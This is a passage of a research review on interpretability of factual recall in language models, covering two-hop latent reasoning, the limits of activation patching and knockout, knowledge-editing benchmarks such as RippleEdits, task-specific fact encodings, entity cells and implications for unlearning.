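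*Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026) studies two-hop retrieval in Ouro, a family of language models with such loops. Later passes in Ouro still change the attention query, the vector that determines which positions a given position attends to, so the second pass does more than repeat the first.

Evidence from ordinary pretrained models is more limited. In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) patched activations in LLaMA 2 7B on questions that link three people. The position of the first relation accounted for 5.43% of the importance when the model failed and 1.66% when it succeeded. In two newer Llama models, the upper layers at that position also mattered more in failures, as expected if the first hop finishes late.

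Storing a fact in the wrong layers can't be the whole problem. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) put all the facts in the prompt, so the model didn't need to recall any from its parameters. The prompt gave three people's birth years, three statements that someone was born in the same year as one of them, and a question. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, still got only about 50% right, when guessing would give 33%. Most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text.

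### Does the bridge entity always come first?

In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the same Patchscopes setup on questions with up to four hops. For two-hop questions, the bridge entity still appeared before the answer. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity appeared at the last subject token around layer 4.6, and the answer appeared at the end of the question around layer 10.1. With four hops the order reversed, with the final answer appearing around layer 4.2 and the first bridge entity around layer 5.6. Biran and colleagues had expected longer queries to work much like two-hop ones.

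Liu and colleagues propose that early MLP sublayers recall many related facts at several positions at once, including facts needed for later hops, and that attention in deeper layers selects among them. Their proposal extends the enrichment step from the recall study. In their account, the early answer would be a provisional candidate rather than the result of a completed chain.

Patchscopes output from early layers is noisy, and a name can appear in it by accident. The reversal in Llama 3's four-hop questions remained after the researchers filtered out suspicious generations. Still, decoding a name from an early layer doesn't show that the model used it there. The sequence Biran and colleagues describe still fits the usual pattern for two-hop queries, but it doesn't seem to be a general procedure for chaining facts.

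### What newer models can do

Newer models are much better at answering two-hop questions without written reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt tested questions such as who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year given by adding technetium's atomic number to 1900. He designed them so that guessing the most common answer would score under 5%. GPT-4 got 9.7% right, Claude Opus 4 got 31% and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Gemini 3 Pro also answered 34% of three-hop questions correctly, while every model was at or near chance on four hops. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt used a workaround and warns of a small chance that its scores are too high.

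The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini include a boost from filler, the numbers from 1 to 300 placed after the question. Without it, Opus 4 scored 17% and Gemini 46%. This bears on the idea that models run out of layers, because filler adds positions but no layers. Information still moves only upwards, so filler can't give it a second pass through the early layers, as back-patching does. Filler still nearly doubled Opus 4's score, perhaps by helping the model finish the first hop sooner.

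Whether a model can combine two facts also depends on where it learned them. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned models including GPT-4o on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a natural one. Zhang and colleagues' account would predict this success when the natural fact comes second, since the model has probably used it in that role during pretraining.

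Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He gives this as one reason his team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding models' mechanisms.

### What patching and knockout can prove

Many researchers treat these interventions as the standard test of cause and effect. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), credits them with establishing "rigorous causal responsibility" and cites the recall study as an example. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, objects that such claims rest on assumptions that researchers often leave unstated. Activation patching, for instance, assumes that the patched components cover every causal route and that the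 patch doesn't open new ones.

Back-patching is especially open to the objection that it creates unnatural states, because layer 9 never normally receives a vector that has been through 20 layers. Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that many kinds of intervention push a model outside its usual range, which can activate circuits that misleadingly confirm a hypothesis. An entity's representation can differ greatly between layers. In Zhang and colleagues' ordinary small model, the bridge entity's representations at layers 1 and 5 had a cosine similarity of about zero, compared with 0.81 in the looped model.

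However, some unnatural states are harmless, and *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that Grant and colleagues also analysed when they are. A badly mismatched vector should also ruin an answer far more often than it corrects one. The corrected queries are therefore reasonable evidence that earlier layers can sometimes use what later layers produce, but weaker evidence that the first run failed because it lacked this second pass.

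Knockout has a different weakness. When researchers remove one component, others may compensate, which Thomas McGrath and colleagues named the "hydra effect" in 2023. In the recall study, blocking the last token's attention to the subject lowered the answer's probability more than blocking its attention to the relation did. Compensation would make both connections look less important than they are, so it can't have caused the drops. But it makes the comparison between them unreliable, because the model may compensate better for one loss than for the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises researchers to combine several kinds of evidence: patching restores a behaviour, removal destroys it, and the effect carries over to new examples.

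A patch can also change the output through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 how this happens when researchers patch only some directions of a vector. One direction may vary with the input but have no effect on the output, while another could affect the output but normally stays constant. A patch along a mixture of the two carries the variation from the first into the second, so the output changes as if the researchers had found the real mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied that this is less common in practice than Makelov's team suggested.

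Hendel and colleagues' task vectors largely avoid this problem because they replace the whole representation with one from a real run, so its directions vary together as they normally do. Tang and colleagues' later experiment is more vulnerable to it because it restored only a small part of the representation. Their control with the other dimensions shows that the choice of directions matters, but not that the model normally relies on the ones they restored.

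Even a perfectly natural patch shows only that a state is enough to produce an answer, and a model may usually reach that answer another way. Decoding Lennon at "Imagine", for example, doesn't guarantee that the model uses his identity to answer, because Patchscopes found the bridge entity in 41–78% of failures, almost the same range as in successes. Knockout shows that the last token often depends on information from "Imagine", but that could be the song's association with Yoko Ono rather than Lennon's identity.

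Zhang and colleagues ran a more direct test in their small model by replacing the bridge entity's representation with one of the same entity taken from an unrelated fact. As training went on, the model gave the right answer more and more often despite the swap, while random noise in the same place hurt accuracy. That model therefore relies on the identity of the bridge entity to produce the answer. Biran and colleagues didn't try the equivalent on LLaMA, which would mean replacing the vector at "Imagine" with one from a prompt that leads to Lennon without mentioning the song.

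## Does a model keep one copy of a fact that can be edited?

A fact can be edited successfully at layers other than those where causal tracing locates it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, which tested the assumption behind ROME that the way to change a fact is to find the layer that stores it and rewrite that layer. They ran causal tracing on 652 facts that GPT-J knew, then used ROME to edit each one at nine different layers. For many facts, tracing pointed to layers 1–3 or 16–20, but editing still worked within layers 4–9, the range that editing methods normally change.

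They measured success by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability an edit achieved:

rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

An edit that raises the probability of "Sony" from 0.02 to 0.99 scores 0.99. If tracing finds the right place to edit, scores should be higher where the tracing effect is stronger. At layer 6, the usual layer to edit in GPT-J, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

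This is partly a ceiling effect, because ROME averaged above 96% at every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to predict. But the result also held for other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these combinations, the layer edited explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to. Since every layer adds to the same running sum, a strong change at one layer can outweigh what the others add. So a successful edit is poor evidence that the model stored the fact at the edited layer, and it doesn't show that the old fact is gone.

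### What else should change

Cohen and colleagues built the RippleEdits benchmark to test what happens to related facts. One of their examples makes Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of the musician Prince, which he isn't. The benchmark has six criteria:

| Criterion | What should be true after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Prince is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
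| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Carminowe is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson, Prince's full name |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is still the same person |

The first four test whether the change spreads, and the last two test for damage.

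The edits come from Wikidata and cover 54 relations. One subset contains 2,000 facts that were new in 2022 and 2023. Two others, one with randomly chosen subjects and one with popular subjects, each contain 1,000 edits that replace a true answer with a false one of the same type, such as London for the capital of France. The abstract gives a total of 5,000 edits, but these subsets add up to 4,000. In *PropMEND*, Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025) used a version with 4,686 edits.

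Cohen and colleagues tested ROME and two other methods: MEMIT, which spreads a similar change over several layers, and MEND, which trains a second network to turn a gradient into an edit. They scored an edit only if the model gave the new answer afterwards, so a low score can't come from an edit that failed to change that answer. They scored a related question only if the model had produced the relevant facts correctly before the edit.

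The three methods averaged between 38% and 66%, depending on the model and subset. They scored at least 86.8% on subject aliasing but were much less reliable on logical generalization. On GPT-J, ROME's logical generalization score was 53.8% for random subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones, which have more related facts to update.

The researchers also tried stating the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", without changing the model's parameters. This beat ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 on LLaMA. With GPT-3, the method averaged 78–90% but scored only 31–69% on logical generalization. On a sample of the logical generalization questions, GPT-3 declined to answer about half the time.

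### What newer editing methods score

Later editing research used the benchmark and worked on the same problem. *ChainEdit* (2025) credits Cohen and colleagues with the first formal account of ripple effects. It uses logical rules to improve logical generalization, which it describes as the hardest criterion.

Newer methods do less damage, but their edits still often fail to carry over to related facts. *SUIT* (2025) reports results for AlphaEdit on 100 edits to popular subjects. AlphaEdit confines its changes to directions that should leave other knowledge intact. It scored 100% on subject aliasing and preservation, but 21% on logical generalization and zero on Compositionality II. SUIT's own method scored 26% and zero on those last two tests.

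Some of the benchmark's questions are also too easy. Liu, Durrett and Choi found that in 1,373 of the 2,959 questions where the edit should matter, the answer already appears in the edit, so a model can copy it. On the rest, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 9.2% before editing and 12.7% with MEMIT. Their method, which trains a network to produce edits that spread to related facts, scored 22.4%, the same as putting the fact in the prompt. On a second dataset, it scored 64.0% with entities and relations familiar from training, but 17.7% in the hardest unfamiliar setting.

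They chose not to filter the questions as Cohen and colleagues had, because the filter gives each method a different test set. These sets can differ greatly in size. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), between 18 and 99 of 100 edits passed the filter, depending on the model and method. Without the filter, though, many questions are about obscure entities that the model never knew.

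Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, compared methods on the same 100 edits and checked that each edit had gone through. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Method | GPT-J 6B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| New fact retrieved into the prompt | 39.6 | 43.8 |
| WISE (a separate memory for edits) | 34.3 | 14.2 |
| INLAY (Singh's own method) | 22.5 | 28.7 |
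| AlphaEdit | 14.1 | 16.8 |
| ROME | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| No edit | 7.4 | 15.2 |

Qwen did slightly worse after ROME edits than with no edit. The test used only 100 edits, so the small differences mean little, but the prompt beat ROME and AlphaEdit by a wide margin on both models.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report much higher scores in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. On Llama 3 8B, their method reached 72% on logical generalization, and ROME reached 54%. However, they gave every method a set of related facts to edit along with the main one, so the scores measure how well a method can make several connected changes rather than how far one change spreads by itself.

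### One fact, several kinds of question

RippleEdits mostly tests other facts that depend on the edited one. Elhelo and colleagues instead kept the fact the same and changed the type of question, which they call the task. A model can complete "The capital city of France is", fill in a blank, answer an open question, choose from four options, pick the option that is *not* the capital, or judge whether a statement is true. A database would look up the same entry for all of these tasks.

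If a model works like that, a fact it learns for one task should soon be available for the others. Elhelo and colleagues wrote this prediction as an inequality:

E(f, t) ≤ max(E(f, t̄), E(·, t))

E(f, t) is the point in training when the model can first retrieve fact f for task t. On the right, E(f, t̄) is when it can first retrieve that fact for any other task, and E(·, t) is when it becomes competent at task t, meaning it can retrieve at least 25% of the facts. Once both have happened, the model should immediately be able to retrieve f for task t.

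They followed 230 facts through 105 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B, whose developers publish its intermediate stages. Of the 1,031 fact-task pairs that could test the prediction, 47.9% failed it. In a 32-billion-parameter model, 50.3% failed.

A single store could still produce some of these failures. A fact might be strong enough for the model to pick Paris from four options, but too weak to put "Paris" ahead of every other word. The results partly fit this. When the model first retrieved a fact in a choice or true-false task, the fact appeared on time in other tasks in only 3–42% of cases, excluding those where the other task was true-false. When the model first retrieved a fact by producing the answer itself, the range was 40–90%. Elhelo and colleagues agree that choosing an answer probably takes less knowledge than producing one.

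They also fitted a statistical model in which the log-probability of a correct answer is the sum of one term for the fact and one for the task. In their view, a single store shouldn't produce an interaction between the two, but the interaction explained 23% of the variance in the final model. However, log-probabilities can't rise above zero, so facts that score differently on a hard task will score more alike on an easy one, which creates an interaction even if there is only one store.

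### Searching for the components behind one answer

The stronger evidence comes from interventions on OLMo-2 and Gemma-2 models. For each fact and task, Elhelo and colleagues trained a mask, a list of on-off switches for all the model's attention heads and MLP neurons. Training adjusted the switches to find a small set of components that passes three tests. For an open question about the capital of France, these are:

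- **Necessary:** with the selected components set to zero, the model should stop answering "Paris".
- **Sufficient:** the researchers replace "France" with meaningless letters and restore only the selected components' activations from a normal run. The model should answer "Paris" again.
- **Specific:** neither intervention should affect other kinds of question about the capital of France, or open questions about other capitals.

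The training objective penalizes a mask for failing each test and for selecting too many components. The researchers then evaluated each mask on new wordings of the questions. For facts about official languages in OLMo-2-7B, zeroing the selected components cut accuracy on the target by 29–89%, depending on the task. Accuracy on other tasks, and on other facts in the same task, changed by at most 8%. Restoring the components recovered 69–102% of the accuracy lost to the meaningless letters. Results for Gemma-2-27B were similar.

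For three of the five relations in the study, the models also had to use the fact in a two-hop question. Of all the tasks, the fact's encoding was most separable when it served as the second hop and least separable in true-false questions. The second-hop result matches Zhang and colleagues' finding in small models that knowing a fact isn't enough to use it as a second hop.

Elhelo and colleagues then let the models reason in writing before answering (chain of thought). On questions about which country a landmark is in, removing a task's own encoding from Gemma-2-9B lowered accuracy by 20–72% for direct answers, but by only 12–30% for chain-of-thought answers. They also removed, for each fact, whichever other task's encoding did the most harm. This lowered accuracy by at most 8% for direct answers and by 11–31% for chain-of-thought answers.

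They conclude that written reasoning uses encodings that belong to other tasks. For example, a model facing a multiple-choice question might first write the plain statement "The Kharga Oasis is in Egypt" and then pick the matching option. A written chain also has more places to go wrong, which could account for part of the second result, but not for why chain of thought lost less in the first.

### Are these separate copies?

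Models have so many components that a search might find a suitable set by chance. Elhelo and colleagues answer that the masks still work on wordings and facts left out of the search. This makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that the model divides its knowledge by task. If a fact depends on many components, and each matters slightly more for some questions than for others, a search could find a separate set for almost any group of questions. One could test this by splitting the wordings of a single task into two arbitrary groups and searching for a separate encoding for each. If that search also succeeded, finding separate encodings for different tasks would be much weaker evidence that the model divides its knowledge by task.

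The specificity penalty steers the search away from any component that several tasks need, so the masks can't show that there is no shared store. When the researchers allowed masks for different tasks to overlap, about 5% of the neurons overlapped, compared with 0.4% for random sets from the same layers. But these masks had the same penalty. The results do show that any shared part isn't enough for a direct answer, since removing the task-specific part does so much damage.

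The model might store a fact once and use a separate mechanism to read it out in each task. Elhelo and colleagues argue against this because removing a task's mechanism would harm every fact in that task, removing the store would harm the fact in every task, and they saw neither effect. A readout mechanism could still be specific to one fact in one task. They argue that such a mechanism would already encode the fact, so the distinction doesn't affect their conclusion. The distinction does matter for editing, because a change to a shared store could still affect every task.

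In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026), Yona, Barzilay and colleagues including Geva found shared components in the form of single MLP neurons that respond consistently to one entity, which they called entity cells. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the best candidates for 200 popular entities were in the first six layers. Reversing and amplifying the activity of the cell for Barack Obama cut the model's score for recalling facts about him from 1.0 to 0.12, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. The effect was similarly selective for 131 of the 200 cells.

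Activating a cell can also restore knowledge. Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X the average representation of an entity and activated that entity's cell. The first token of a correct answer then appeared among the model's top five predictions for 63.3% of questions, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's cell. They chose the best activation strength for each entity, which inflates the result, and the effects were weaker in other model families. Some entities also share a cell, as Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid do.

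An entity cell probably gives a model access to many facts rather than storing them all, and Yona and colleagues describe it as an access point to distributed circuits. If a model needs the same cell to answer several kinds of question about France, Elhelo and colleagues' search would exclude it. So the two findings are compatible, because a model could identify an entity in one place and still use different components to answer different questions about it.

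Hochman and colleagues found redundancy even within a single kind of prompt. For about 80% of facts in both their models, they could route the subject's representation through an alternative set of layers and still get the right answer. The alternative routes ended later, at layer 14 on average in LLaMA 3.1 8B instead of layer 5. For about a third of prompts, they could also join the start of one route to the end of the other.

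Even if backups are common, they may not take over by themselves when a few components fail, which could explain why removing a small encoding still does damage. Hochman and colleagues forced the representation along the alternative routes, and they don't know whether models use them in normal runs. Their experiments also don't show how many copies of a fact there are, because two routes may share some of their layers. Elhelo and colleagues leave that count to future work as well. They studied only 17–51 facts per model and relation, all of which the model could already retrieve in every task, so less familiar knowledge may be organised differently.

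Hochman and colleagues also offer an explanation for Hase's puzzle. If a representation has to pass through several steps, an edit can succeed by interfering with any of them, whether or not that step stores the fact.

### What this means for editing and unlearning

Unlearning aims to remove knowledge from a model, for example because it is private or dangerous. Elhelo and colleagues warn that a method aimed at one kind of question may leave the fact available through other kinds, or through chain of thought. In their Gemma experiment, the largest loss was 72% for direct answers but 30% with reasoning, so a narrow test could be misleading. The experiment is close to a worst case, because they designed the masks to spare other tasks. Still, anyone who claims to have erased a fact should test it with several kinds of question and let the model reason. Targeting an entity cell might erase a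 fact more thoroughly, but it would also remove much of what the model knows about that entity.

The evidence only partly fits the idea that this separation also explains the ripple failures, with an edit changing the encoding behind one kind of prompt and missing the others. Most RippleEdits questions involve a second fact, and even a database with exactly one entry per fact wouldn't update Carminowe's siblings without a rule that siblinghood is mutual. Edits did best on subject aliasing, the criterion that comes closest to asking for the same fact in another way.

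If an edit failed because an untouched copy of the fact remained, the model should keep giving the old answer. Cohen and colleagues classified 200 of ROME's failures in each of three models and found the old answer in only 20–27% of them. In the rest, the model declined to answer or produced something wrong or unrelated. Leftover copies could explain the old answers, but most of the failures look more like damage or confusion.

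Compositionality II is the best candidate for a link, because it uses the edited fact as a second hop, where the encodings were most separate. That separation could explain why AlphaEdit and SUIT scored zero. Another possible explanation is Biran and colleagues' account, in which the model identifies the founder of Paisley Park Records only after the edited layers have run.

Elhelo and colleagues removed encodings but didn't edit any facts, so their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. A direct test would be to edit a fact with ROME, ask about it in all of their tasks, and check whether the edit fails most often where the encodings overlap least.
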